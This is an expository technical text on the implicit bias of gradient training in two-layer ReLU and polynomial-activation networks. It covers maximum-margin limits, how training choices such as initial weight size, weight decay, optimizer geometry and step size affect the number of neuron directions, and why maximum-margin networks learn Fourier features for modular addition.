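The squared ReLU network satisfies every assumption of the theorem, including convergence, and its limit has the maximum margin, but its effective width is infinite. With 1,000 neurons instead of infinitely many, about 125 start in the positive quadrant with a positive sign, and they end up pointing in about 125 different directions. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that a two-neuron solution exists, but training doesn't reach it.

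Perpendicular inputs are a borderline case for squared ReLU. If two inputs are 60° apart, the squared ReLU certificate has a single peak halfway between them, and the neurons merge. But random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For unit-length inputs with inner product 0.01, neurons in the best direction grow only 1% faster than neurons aligned with either input, compared with 41% for ReLU, so merging would be extremely slow.

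Chizat and Bach also proved a partial result for ReLU. They replaced the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs, so that the kinks of individual neurons average out, and started each neuron with input and output weights of equal size, which keeps the input weights from reaching zero. The result needs a stronger convergence assumption, that the slopes of J converge uniformly and the limit J∞ has a continuous slope. They call this assumption "arguably too strong" and point out that it fails if, in the limit, the strengths p are concentrated on finitely many inputs.

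We can prove finiteness for ReLU networks when there are finitely many support vectors, because these determine the regions on which the certificate is linear. But J∞ then has kinks, which the ReLU theorem on training does not allow, so the two theorems never apply to the same network. To conclude that gradient flow on a wide ReLU network ends with few neuron directions, we would need a version of the training theorem that allows kinks in J∞.

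### Partial results for ReLU networks

Several papers prove convergence for ReLU-type neurons at finite width, but only for special data. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) studies leaky ReLU networks on linearly separable, symmetric data. It proves that, for small enough initial weights, gradient flow on a network with m neurons converges in direction to a global maximum of the margin with probability at least 1 − 2^−(m−1), which is 99.8% for ten neurons. The limiting classifier is linear, so two distinct leaky ReLU neurons can represent it.

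*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies ordinary ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data, where inputs of the same class point in broadly similar directions and inputs of different classes do not. It proves that the hidden-layer outputs for all training inputs in a class align with one another, and describes the limit using the direction that separates those inputs from the origin with the largest margin.

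Nguyen (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, analysed the harder case of data that no linear classifier can separate, using a network of two ReLU neurons with one-dimensional inputs and the logistic loss. He proved that gradient descent converges in direction to an explicit maximum-margin vector, even with large constant step sizes. The proof uses a cone in weight space that contains every perfect classifier. Inside this cone, training becomes a piecewise version of logistic regression.

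Extensions of the 2020 theorem have kept its method of proof. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) adapts the proof to losses that weight some examples more than others. The limit solves the same maximum-margin problem because the weights are constant factors, while the differences in influence between points with different margins grow exponentially.

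### Why training only the output layer gives a kernel method

Suppose that we draw the input weights at random, fix them and train only the output weights. The network is then a linear predictor whose inputs are the neurons' responses. Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies directly, so gradient descent converges in direction to the output weights with the least sum of squares that achieve a margin of 1. In this solution, the output weight of a neuron with direction v is proportional to

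Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ (v·xᵢ)₊

where αᵢ ≥ 0 and only support vectors have non-zero αᵢ. Substituting these weights into the network gives

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

where k(x, x′) is the average of (v·x)₊(v·x′)₊ over the neurons. This is a support vector machine with kernel k. As the width goes to infinity, the average over random neurons becomes an integral with a known closed form, and the implicit norm becomes the kernel norm F2.

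In the two-point example, with directions spread evenly over the circle, k is 0.25 between a training point and itself and 0.08 between the two points. Both outputs are 1 when α₁ = α₂ = 1/(0.25 + 0.08) ≈ 3.03. This is the constant in the earlier F2 solution, which keeps three quarters of the neurons active at any width.

The theory of this restricted training is much more complete. Chizat and Bach proved that, with step sizes that don't shrink over time, the best margin reached in t steps approaches the maximum at a rate of 1/√t. Standard convex algorithms can also solve this maximum-margin problem, but the variation-norm version is hard in general.

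### Experiments with both kinds of training

Chizat and Bach compared the two kinds of training on ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. They placed nine small disks on a three-by-three grid, assigned each disk a random class and drew the first two coordinates of each input from the disks. Any other coordinates were uniform noise between −½ and ½. Disks of different classes are at least 1/8 apart, regardless of the number of noise coordinates.

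Bach and Chizat trained networks on four random datasets with two-dimensional inputs. Training both layers gave a decision boundary made of straight segments with corners, as expected from a network dominated by a few directions. Training only the output layer gave a smooth boundary. They explain the smoothness by the kernel norm, which is infinite for any function that is not differentiable at least d/2 times, where d is the input dimension.

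Chizat and Bach then measured test error over 20 independent runs, first varying the number of examples with 15 input dimensions, then varying the dimension with 256 examples. Training both layers gave the lower test error. The error of the fully trained networks still depended on the dimension d, which they attribute to the inputs getting longer, roughly like √d, as noise coordinates are added.

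Their generalization bound explains the difference between the two methods. Let R be the largest input length and Δ the distance between the classes after projection onto the best r dimensions. The main term of the bound is proportional to

(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n

with a slightly larger exponent in the exact statement. For the variation norm, r can be the number of dimensions that matter, here 2. For the kernel norm, r must be the full input dimension. With 15 dimensions, R is about 1.94 and Δ is 1/8, so the power of R/Δ is about 950 for the variation norm and 5 × 10¹⁰ for the kernel norm. Even the smaller value, divided by √256 = 16, is far above 1, so the bound accounts for the advantage of training both layers but says nothing useful about the actual error.

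Chizat and Bach also tested the corollary on margins by varying the width, with 256 examples in 15 dimensions and 30 runs per width, and measuring the margin for the variation norm at the end of training. They used ReLU networks, which the corollary does not cover. They measured margins and errors but not the number of distinct neurons, so the experiment does not show how far the neurons had merged.

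In a last experiment, they drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 40 and began with a small step size. The network first approached the maximum-margin classifier of the kernel method obtained by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights. It later moved to the maximum-margin classifier of the variation norm. The bias we observe therefore depends on when training stops.

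## Training choices that merge neurons or keep them spread out

Chizat and Bach's theorem describes very wide networks after unlimited training. In a training run of ordinary length, the number of directions a network ends up using also depends on the size of the initial weights, noise, weight decay, the optimizer and the step size.

### Small initial weights

When all the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost zero on every training point, so for a while each point pulls on the neurons with constant strength. Lai and colleagues write out the gradient for a single ReLU neuron, and we can read its early motion from that formula. Let rᵢ be yᵢ for the squared loss or yᵢ/2 for the logistic loss. For a neuron with direction v, let

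G(v) = Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢ, summed over the points for which the neuron is on.

If |a| = ‖w‖ and s is the sign of a, then

dv/dt = s (G(v) − (v·G(v)) v)

d log ‖w‖/dt = s v·G(v)

These are the equations of motion for wide networks from the previous section, with the strengths of the training points frozen at their initial values. The neuron's length does not appear in the first equation, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a larger one. A neuron's length grows exponentially, and a neuron that starts smaller takes longer to affect the output, so it has more time to turn before the errors change. Maennel and colleagues described this early alignment in 2018, according to Liang and colleagues' survey of earlier work.

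In the two-point example with the squared loss and both targets equal to 1, a neuron in the positive quadrant with a positive output weight responds to both points, so G = (1, 1). Its weights move only along (1, 1), so their perpendicular component stays fixed. Suppose the neuron starts 40° away from (1, 1) with length 0.001. When its length reaches 0.1, it is 0.4° away and still adds less than 0.01 to the output. A neuron that starts at the same angle with length 0.05 is still 19° away when its length reaches 0.1.

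Neurons that start in the quadrants (+, −) and (−, +) turn toward (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions of network B, so alignment alone leaves neurons along three directions. But when the initial weights are small, the neurons along (0.71, 0.71), which grow faster, have a long time to outgrow the others. Suppose one neuron starts along each of the three directions, all with the same length, and gradient flow runs until the network fits the targets.

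| Starting length | Final weight of each slower neuron, relative to the fastest |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.03% |

In the earlier run, which started from weights of length about 1, the slower neurons kept a large share of the weight long after the network had fitted the data. Starting from small weights makes the weight much more concentrated by the time the network first fits the data.

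The number of directions left after alignment depends on the data. A positive neuron that is on for a positively labelled point moves toward that point, which raises the neuron's response to every other point that has a positive inner product with that point. Suppose inputs in the same class have positive inner products with one another and inputs in different classes have negative ones. Every positive neuron that responds to any positive point then ends up on for all the positive points and off for all the negative ones. These neurons share one activation pattern, so they align with one direction. Negative neurons that respond to any negative point likewise align with a single direction of their own.

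Most proofs of full convergence to few directions assume data with similarly strong structure. For classification, Liang and colleagues list proofs for orthogonally separable data (Phuong and Lampert, 2021), symmetric separable data (Lyu and colleagues, 2021) and positively correlated data (Min and colleagues, 2024). For regression, there are proofs for perpendicular inputs (Boursier and colleagues, 2022), targets generated by a single neuron (Chistikov and colleagues, 2023) and a training set of three points (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025). These proofs typically also require small enough starting weights or a balance between the two layers.

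For perpendicular inputs, Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches the least-norm fit. If the inputs have length one, the dual certificate shows that this fit has only one positive neuron and one negative neuron. The positive neuron points along the sum of the inputs with positive targets, each weighted by its target, and the negative neuron is built the same way from the inputs with negative targets. But, as with maximum-margin networks on perpendicular inputs, a neuron can reach the positive direction only if it starts out active on every input with a positive target. With 20 such inputs, the best placed positive neuron in a network of 1,000 typically starts out active on only 16 or 17, so it takes several neurons to fit them all.

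Small starting weights can also prevent a network from fitting its data. Suppose the inputs are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with targets 1, 0.5 and 1. If the bias is treated as the weight of a constant input, all three inputs have positive inner products with one another. Every positive neuron that responds to any of them therefore turns on for all three and aligns with the constant input. The negative neurons move the other way, switch off for all three inputs and receive no further gradient.

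From then on, every neuron that is active on any data point is active on all of them, so the network's output is a straight line over the range of the data. Training converges to the best such line, the constant 0.83, with a loss of 0.083. A network with three neurons can fit the points exactly, as 0.5 + (x)₊ + (−x)₊. But if the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow doesn't find this fit, however wide the network is, because no neuron that still gets a gradient has a kink between the data points.

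Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe a theorem for a simpler model, linear regression in which the unknown vector is written as the entrywise product of several vectors. Gradient flow from small starting weights ends near the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse. They present the extension to nonlinear networks as a conjecture.

### Noise with weight decay

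The outcome of early alignment depends on where the neurons start. Adding noise and weight decay can remove this dependence. In the noisy version of SGD that Liang and colleagues study, each step with step size s also shrinks the weights and adds Gaussian noise of variance 2s/β to each one. The quantity 1/β is called the temperature. As the width goes to infinity and the step size to zero, the distribution of neurons follows an equation that Mei and colleagues analysed in 2018. They proved that, for bounded and smooth neurons, this distribution converges to a single stationary distribution, whatever the starting distribution within a broad class. Its density at neuron parameters θ = (a, w, b) is proportional to exp(−βΨ(θ)), where

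Ψ(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) a (w·xᵢ + b)₊ + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

Here M is the number of training points and λ is the strength of weight decay.

The dual certificate shows why low temperatures favour few directions. Let r be the length of (w, b), let v be the neuron's direction and set pᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(λM) in the certificate η. Then

Ψ = (λ/2) [(a − ηr)² + (1 − η²) r²]

If |η(v)| < 1, Ψ rises with the square of the neuron's size, so the noise moves the neuron only about 1/√(βλ(1 − η²)) from the origin. With λ = 0.01 and β = 10⁶, this distance is 0.01 when η = 0 and 0.07 when η = 0.99. If |η(v)| = 1, Ψ is zero along the line a = ηr, so the neuron can grow along that line without raising Ψ. As the temperature goes to zero, neurons in directions where |η(v)| < 1 shrink to zero.

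Shevchenko and colleagues (2022) first used this setting to limit the number of kinks, showing that for one-dimensional inputs the limiting function has at most three between any two neighbouring training inputs. If there are three, two of them lie exactly on the inputs.

Liang and colleagues extended the result to inputs of any dimension and to the neurons themselves. Let P be the number of ways a hyperplane that touches no training input can split the inputs into two groups, including the split that leaves one group empty. Each split corresponds to two regions of neuron directions, since the neuron can be on for either group. As in the finiteness proof for least-norm solutions, the number of regions limits the number of directions. The region where the neuron is off for every input contributes none, so the weights collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions. For ten points in general position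 in the plane, P is 46 and the bound is 91, one less than the 92 regions that limit least-norm solutions.

They also proved that no two of the remaining directions have the same activation pattern. Two directions can't even differ only in that one neuron is on for an input that lies at the other's threshold. Near-copies of a neuron, such as two with slightly different kinks between the same data points, therefore merge in the limit. Every remaining direction is on for at least one training input.

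Merging does not always minimize the number of neurons. Shevchenko and colleagues studied the inputs −10 and 10, both with target 2, and showed that the limiting function cannot be linear between them. Liang and colleagues showed that it can have kinks only at −0.1 and 0.1. A single constant neuron could fit both points with a total weight of 2, but two neurons, one along each input, need only 0.40. For inputs −x and x, the constant neuron has the smaller total weight only if x is below √3 ≈ 1.73.

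In the 1,000-neuron run mentioned at the outset, Liang and colleagues used nine points in the plane. For nine points in general position, the bound is 73 directions. The weights started with a standard deviation of 0.001, weight decay was 0.01, and SGD ran for two million steps of size 0.001. They discarded neurons shorter than 10⁻⁸ and grouped the rest by direction, with no two in a group more than 0.045° apart.

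In this run, weight decay shrinks a neuron that gets no gradient from the data by a factor of e⁴⁰, which puts it far below the cut-off. Liang and colleagues added no Gaussian noise, so the only randomness came from sampling the training points. The starting weights were also small enough for early alignment, so the experiment does not show which of the two mechanisms merged the neurons.

Liang and colleagues note that their theorems require infinite width and a weight decay that stays positive. Shevchenko and colleagues' result on kinks also covers weight decay that goes to zero. At any positive temperature the neurons have a continuous distribution, so only the zero-temperature limit has finitely many directions. The proofs use a bounded, smoothed version of the ReLU and remove the smoothing and the bound at the end. It is not known whether the stationary distributions then converge to a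 single limit, even for one-dimensional inputs, so the theorems describe any limit that a sequence of these distributions reaches. Sequences whose predicted functions converge always exist, but the theorem about the neurons' directions assumes a stronger kind of convergence, which Liang and colleagues could not establish in general.

The bound also grows with the number of training points, and the paper's experiments suggest that it is too high. The theorem gives no estimate of how long the noise takes to move neurons out of a poor arrangement, such as the straight line in the three-point example.

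### The optimizer's geometry

In standard gradient descent, a weight's speed depends only on its gradient. Mirror flow also makes the speed depend on the weight's current size. Jacobs and Montúfar compare two families of mirror flow, each with a smoothing parameter κ:

- the hyperbolic entropy map, which moves a weight θ at √(θ² + κ) times its gradient;
- the smoothed power map of order p, which moves it at 1/((p − 1)|θ|^(p−2) + κ) times its gradient.

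With κ = 0.1, the hyperbolic map moves a weight of 10 about 30 times as fast as a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient, so large weights pull further ahead. The power map with p = 3 and κ = 1 moves the weight of 10 about 17 times more slowly than the weight of 0.1, which lets small weights catch up.

Jacobs and Montúfar prove that, once the network fits the data, the direction of the weights converges to that of a KKT point of a margin problem, as it does for gradient flow. The norm in this problem is the sum of absolute values (ℓ1) for the hyperbolic map and the ℓp norm for the power map with p ≥ 2. For a two-layer network, they rewrite the objective as

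minimize Σⱼ |cⱼ|^(α/2) subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for all i

Here α is 1 for the hyperbolic map and p for the power map, and cⱼ = aⱼ‖wⱼ‖, with the length measured in the same norm. Setting α = 2 gives the variation norm. For other values of α, splitting a neuron into copies of itself changes the objective.

| How a total coefficient of 2 is divided | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
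| Two equal copies | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 equal copies | 14.1 | 2 | 0.28 |

The hyperbolic map therefore tends to produce few active neurons, as coordinate descent does, and the power map with p above 2 tends to produce many, as sign descent does. Neither outcome is certain, because the theorem again guarantees only a KKT point.

To test the prediction, Jacobs and Montúfar labelled 200 points on the unit circle with a three-neuron teacher network and trained students with 100 neurons and no biases. They raised the learning rate as the loss fell and stopped when the loss was below 10⁻⁵⁰. The table shows the average normalized margins over six runs. The last column, calculated from the first two, is the ratio ‖θ‖₁²/‖θ‖₂². This ratio equals k when k weights have the same size and the rest are zero, and it never exceeds the number of non-zero weights.

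| Method | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | Effective number of weights, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic map | 3.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.76 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 |
| Gradient descent | 1.83 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁴ | 161 |
| Power map, p = 3 | 1.19 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.91 × 10⁻⁴ | 245 |

Each neuron has three weights, so eight weights correspond to about three neurons, as many as the teacher has. Gradient descent must have used at least 54 neurons and the power map at least 82. Yet the three networks' ℓ2 margins are within about 6% of one another, so you can infer very little about the number of active neurons from a large ℓ2 margin.

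In Jacobs and Montúfar's plots of the input weights, the power map kept all its neurons active but aligned them with the teacher's directions. The hyperbolic map put most of the weight on a few neurons along the same directions, while gradient descent left weights scattered around the origin. Jacobs and Montúfar call the power map's solution dense, but its effective width may be small because its neurons share the teacher's directions. Gradient descent had more active neurons than the hyperbolic map and fewer than the power map, but its weights were the most scattered in direction.

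How closely a run approaches these limits depends on κ, because both maps behave like gradient descent while the weights are small compared with the smoothing. With a fixed learning rate and 10,000 epochs, the hyperbolic map reached ℓ1 margins between 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, at most half the value in the table. With p = 3 and κ = 10, the neurons still looked like those of gradient descent after 100,000 epochs. Jacobs and Montúfar show that the training time needed to get close to the limit can grow exponentially with the number of weights n unless κ shrinks as n grows. For the hyperbolic map, κ = 1/n² is small enough.

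They also trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network trained with the hyperbolic map had more first-layer weights near zero and lost less accuracy when they deleted its smallest weights. That network's validation accuracy was 82.0%, against 81.3% for both gradient descent and a power map with p = 10. The distribution of last-layer weights was nearly the same for all the methods.

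Sign descent is the closest simple model of Adam. Adam's first step is a sign descent step, and in Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments Adam still behaved like sign descent just after fitting the data. The model predicts that neurons compete very differently under Adam than under gradient descent. Under gradient descent, a neuron grows in proportion to its size, so small differences in growth rate become large differences in weight. Sign descent instead grows every neuron that gets a gradient by the same amount per step.

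In the two-point example with small starting weights, sign descent therefore turns the positive neurons toward the same three directions as gradient descent, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but none of them outgrows the others, and the neurons of network B keep growing alongside those of network A. This calculation applies to idealized sign steps, and Adam's steps differ from these as its running averages of the gradients change.

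Networks trained with Adam did end up with few kinks or neurons in experiments by Drabik and colleagues and by Del Grande and colleagues, but both groups included an explicit penalty on the weights in the training objective.

### Large step sizes

Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the loss surface is flat enough. On a quadratic with curvature h, each step multiplies the offset from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance grows if h exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.4, it can settle only where the largest curvature is at most 5.

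Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, use this limit to bound the weights of two-layer ReLU networks trained with the squared loss. If L is the training loss, averaged over the data, and no input is longer than R, then

Σⱼ |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖ gⱼ ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1) √(2L)

where ‖wⱼ‖ leaves out the bias. For a network that fits the data exactly, the right side is 2 when η = 0.4 and 9.5 when η = 0.1, so larger steps allow less total weight.

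The factor gⱼ contains the square of the share of training points for which the neuron is on, multiplied by its average response to those points and a term for their average position. The same formula is applied to the mirror-image neuron, which is on exactly where this one is off, and gⱼ is the smaller of the two values. Other things equal, a neuron that is on for 1% of the data has a factor 1/2,500 as large as a neuron that is on for half of it. Flatness therefore limits the weight of neurons whose kinks pass through the middle of the data, but hardly restricts neurons that respond to a few points at the edge.

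This is a bound on a weighted version of the variation norm with free biases, and like a bound on the unweighted norm, it does not limit the number of neurons. It applies to every network at which training can stay, whereas the results on finitely many neurons are about networks that minimize a norm.

How much the bound constrains training depends on the geometry of the data. On a sphere, a hyperplane can cut off any single point from the rest. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues use this to fit any n distinct points on the unit sphere with at most n neurons, while keeping the curvature below 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D is the largest absolute target. With 100 points and targets between −1 and 1, the curvature is at most 1.03, so the network is stable for any step size up to 1.94. Each neuron can be active on a single training point, and because the loss averages over all the points, its contribution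 to the curvature scales as 1/n. A large step size therefore does not rule out a network with as many directions as training points.

One experiment compared two kinds of data in 50 dimensions, points spread evenly over a sphere and points on 20 lines. Both networks had 1,000 neurons and were trained on noisy targets with a step size of 0.4. With the sphere data, most neurons ended up firing on less than 10% of the points, and many of these had large weights. The network memorized the noise, with an error of 1.02 relative to the true function when the noise had variance 1. With the line data, many neurons fired on 10% to 40% of the points, and the error was 0.07. Neurons that respond to many points make memorizing harder, but we can't determine from their activation rates how many distinct directions they have.

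In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks in which each neuron sees only small patches of the input, as in a convolutional layer. The factor in the bound then depends on the geometry of the patches rather than that of the whole inputs. When the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere and the patches are small, the bound controls the error on new data, while the corresponding guarantee for fully connected networks becomes vacuous. If a hyperplane can separate individual patches from all the rest, the network can again memorize its training data while remaining flat. They found that the patches of CIFAR-10 images are concentrated enough to make this difficult.

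For classification with the logistic loss, flatness restricts the weights even less in the long run, because the curvature shrinks with the loss.

### Large initial weights

If the initial weights are large enough, a wide network can fit its data while its neurons hardly move. Suppose that a network with m neurons outputs

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ (wⱼ·x)₊

and that every weight starts at a size of about 1. If each neuron changes by an amount δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m · δ/√m = δ√m. To change the output by 1, each neuron therefore needs to move by only about 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, that is 0.01, which turns a neuron by roughly half a degree. If we divide the sum by m instead, as in the mean-field limit, each neuron has to move by about 1, which is enough to change its direction completely.

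The first case is the neural tangent kernel scaling, also called the lazy or kernel regime. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that the implicit bias in this regime is toward a small kernel norm and that the network learns no features. Neurons that start in random directions barely change direction, so the effective width stays close to the number of neurons.

The loss function determines whether the neurons stay spread out. With the logistic loss, the weights keep growing until they have moved far compared with their initial size, which is why Chizat and Bach's network with very large initial weights eventually moved away from the kernel classifier. With the squared loss, the gradient vanishes once the network fits its targets, so without weight decay the neurons stay spread out however long training continues.

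## Modular addition as a test: what maximum-margin neurons compute

The results so far limit how many directions a network's neurons take, but they don't determine what the neurons compute. Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which we know both. The inputs are whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and the correct answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, for example, the inputs 100 and 50 give 37.

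Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns modular addition by turning numbers into rotations of a circle. Many other methods would work. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues asked why networks learn this one, and proved that in a two-layer network it follows from maximizing the margin.

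### The network and the norm that suits it

Their network has p outputs, one for each possible answer, and predicts the answer with the largest output. Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for the first number, v for the second and r for the outputs. On the input (a, b), it adds

(u(a) + v(b))² r(c)

to the output for answer c. The square takes the place of the ReLU, and there are no biases. The margin on an input is the output for the right answer minus the largest of the other outputs.

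Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c³, so the network is homogeneous of order 3. This changes what the ordinary norm favours. To split a neuron into two copies that together compute the same function, we divide its weights by the cube root of 2. The sum of squared weights then rises by 26%, whereas for a ReLU neuron it would stay the same. Morwani and colleagues therefore use the L2,3 norm,

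(Σⱼ ‖ωⱼ‖³)^(1/3)

where ‖ωⱼ‖ is the length of the list of all 3p weights of neuron j. Splitting a neuron doesn't change this norm, so it plays the role here that the ordinary norm plays for ReLU networks. As with weight decay, a vanishingly small penalty on it leads to the maximum margin at the global minimum, since *Regularization Matters* proved this for any norm.

### Why the best neuron has a single frequency

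The proof starts with an upper bound on the margin. We replace the largest wrong output with the average of all the wrong outputs, and the smallest margin over the inputs with the average over all p² inputs. Neither change can lower the result, which we call the network's score. Unlike the margin, the score is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, each proportional to the cube of the neuron's length. A network of norm 1 therefore can't score higher than the best single neuron of length 1, so its margin can't exceed that neuron's score. This is the dual certificate argument again, with equal weight on every input.

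To find the best neuron, we expand the square into u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). For a fixed a, the right answer takes every value once as b varies, so u(a)² raises the right and wrong outputs equally on average. The same is true of v(b)², so only 2u(a)v(b) contributes to the score.

Any list of p numbers, for odd p, is a constant plus a sum of (p − 1)/2 cosine waves,

cos(2πζa/p + phase), ζ = 1, …, (p − 1)/2

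each with its own size and phase. The frequency ζ is the number of full cycles the wave makes as a goes from 0 to p. Interpretability researchers call such waves Fourier features when they find them in a network's weights. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies.

Suppose u and v contain waves of the same frequency ζ with phases α and β. Writing x for 2πζa/p and y for 2πζb/p, their product is

cos(x + α) cos(y + β) = ½ cos(x + y + α + β) + ½ cos(x − y + α − β)

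The first term depends only on a + b, which is what the task requires. It adds to the score if r also contains a wave of frequency ζ, and it adds most if the phase of that wave is α + β. Products of waves with different frequencies average to zero. The score is therefore proportional to

Σ_ζ U(ζ) V(ζ) R(ζ) cos(α_ζ + β_ζ − δ_ζ)

where U, V and R are the sizes of the waves in u, v and r, and α_ζ, β_ζ and δ_ζ are their phases.

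At each frequency the three sizes should be equal and the cosine should be 1. If a frequency then holds a share s of the neuron's squared weights, it contributes in proportion to s^(3/2). The exponent is above 1, so concentrating the weight on one frequency is best. A neuron divided equally between two frequencies scores 71% as much as a neuron with one, and a neuron divided equally among 56 scores 13% as much. The best neurons are therefore exactly those in which u, v and r are waves of a single shared frequency and equal size, with phases α, β and α + β. Their score is

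√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

which is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for p = 113.

### Why the network needs every frequency

The bound is useful only if some network attains it. Morwani and colleagues construct one from eight neurons per frequency. The wave cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p) expands into four products of three factors, each factor a sine or cosine of a, b or c alone. Two neurons can compute each product, because

(x + y)² z − (x − y)² z = 4xyz

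Adding the waves for all frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one. Every input therefore has the same margin and all wrong answers tie, so neither averaging step changes the result and the margin equals the upper bound. The construction uses 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for the 56 frequencies when p = 113.

The bound is attainable, so every maximum-margin network must attain it. To do so, the network must use only the best neurons, give all inputs the same margin, and give all wrong answers the same output. Its output is therefore a single spike at c = a + b on top of a level that doesn't depend on c. The spike contains equal amounts of every frequency, and only neurons of frequency ζ can supply its wave of frequency ζ. The terms u(a)² and v(b)² do produce waves at double a neuron's frequency, but each depends on only one input, while the spike's waves depend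 on a + b. Every maximum-margin network therefore uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

A network with square activations can solve the task without this structure. Morwani and colleagues also describe one that memorizes the answer to each input, using two neurons per input, or 25,538 for p = 113. Each of its weight lists has a single non-zero entry, so each list contains every frequency equally. Even after we balance the sizes of its weights, its normalized margin is only 13% of the maximum.

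### Phases form a continuous family

There are finitely many frequencies, but each has a continuous two-dimensional family of best neurons, because the phases α and β can take any values from 0 to 2π. All neurons in a family have the same score. In the squared ReLU example, the certificate likewise reached its maximum on a whole arc of directions.

A finite set of phases is enough, and it can be smaller than eight per frequency. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) found in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that, in the same architecture, six neurons per frequency can produce the wave exactly. For neuron i, from 0 to 5, the phases of u and v sum to 60° × i and their difference alternates between 0° and 180°, so the unwanted terms cancel. All six can have the form that Morwani and colleagues found to be optimal, so 3(p − 1) neurons attain the maximum margin, or 336 for p = 113.

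Rotating a set of six neurons gives another set that works equally well. The rotation shifts every phase of u by one angle, every phase of v by a second angle and every phase of r by their sum. A maximum-margin network can contain any number of these sets for each frequency, so only its actual width limits its effective width. Such a network has 56 frequencies whatever its width, but it may have 336 neuron directions or several thousand.

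The best neurons do form a finite list in the parity task, another case Morwani and colleagues study. The inputs are n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a fixed set of k of them. With activation zᵏ, every neuron of a maximum-margin network ignores the irrelevant inputs and gives the k relevant ones weights of equal magnitude. Only the signs can vary, so for k = 4 there are at most 16 neuron directions, and eight neurons are enough to reach the maximum margin.

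### Experiments with all the frequencies

Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, where the theorem requires 280. They ran gradient descent for 40,000 steps with a small penalty on the L2,3 norm, doubling the learning rate ten times to make up for the shrinking gradient. The normalized margin approached the theoretical maximum. In almost every neuron, one frequency accounted for practically all the power (the sum of the squared wave sizes) of the input weights. The neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, about 14 to each.

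They also trained a ReLU network with the ordinary norm as the penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover. The neurons again covered the frequencies almost evenly, but a typical neuron had only about 90% of its power at its strongest frequency. The proof depends on expanding the square activation into a few waves, and a ReLU produces many more.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers, with activation zᵏ and the L2,k+1 norm. Each neuron of a maximum-margin network still has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its k input phases, and the network still uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. A width of 2^(2k−2) (p − 1) is sufficient, so each additional number quadruples this width, though they note that a smaller one may be enough.

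The main experiment added four numbers modulo 47. It used 2,944 neurons, exactly the sufficient width, and trained on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. Each trained neuron had a single frequency, and together they covered all 23 frequencies almost evenly, with about 128 neurons per frequency. Summing more numbers therefore leaves the list of frequencies unchanged but greatly increases the number of neurons the construction uses for each.

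### Why some trained networks use only a few frequencies

Other trained networks rely on only some of the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues tracked their transformer's progress by computing its loss with only a set of "key frequencies" and again without them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a transformer has a different architecture and norm, but it leaves open why training would not use every frequency.

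A network needs only one frequency to classify every input correctly, since cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p) is largest at the right answer. But the margin of a one-frequency network is tiny, because the nearest wrong answers score almost as high. The table compares four networks for p = 31, which has 15 frequencies. Each network has six equally large neurons for each frequency it uses. The last column uses the ordinary norm, the root of the sum of squared weights, and sets the network with all 15 frequencies to 100%.

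| Frequencies | Neurons | Margin under the L2,3 norm | Margin under the ordinary norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2% | 8% |
| 1, 5, 6 | 18 | 37% | 83% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 | 30 | 67% | 116% |
| all 15 | 90 | 100% | 100% |

Under the L2,3 norm, the network with all 15 frequencies has the largest margin, as the theorem requires. Under the ordinary norm, a network with only five frequencies has a larger margin, because this norm penalizes dividing the weight among many neurons. Weight decay and the margin theorem for gradient flow both use the ordinary norm, so training a network with square activations in the usual way may favor leaving out frequencies. This explanation doesn't apply to two-layer ReLU networks, where a neuron can be split without changing the ordinary norm. Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network did use all the frequencies.

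Even under the L2,3 norm, the result depends on the task. Morwani and colleagues also studied multiplication in other finite groups, where irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. A maximum-margin network uses every non-trivial representation for the groups of all permutations of three, four or five objects, but may use only a subset for other groups.

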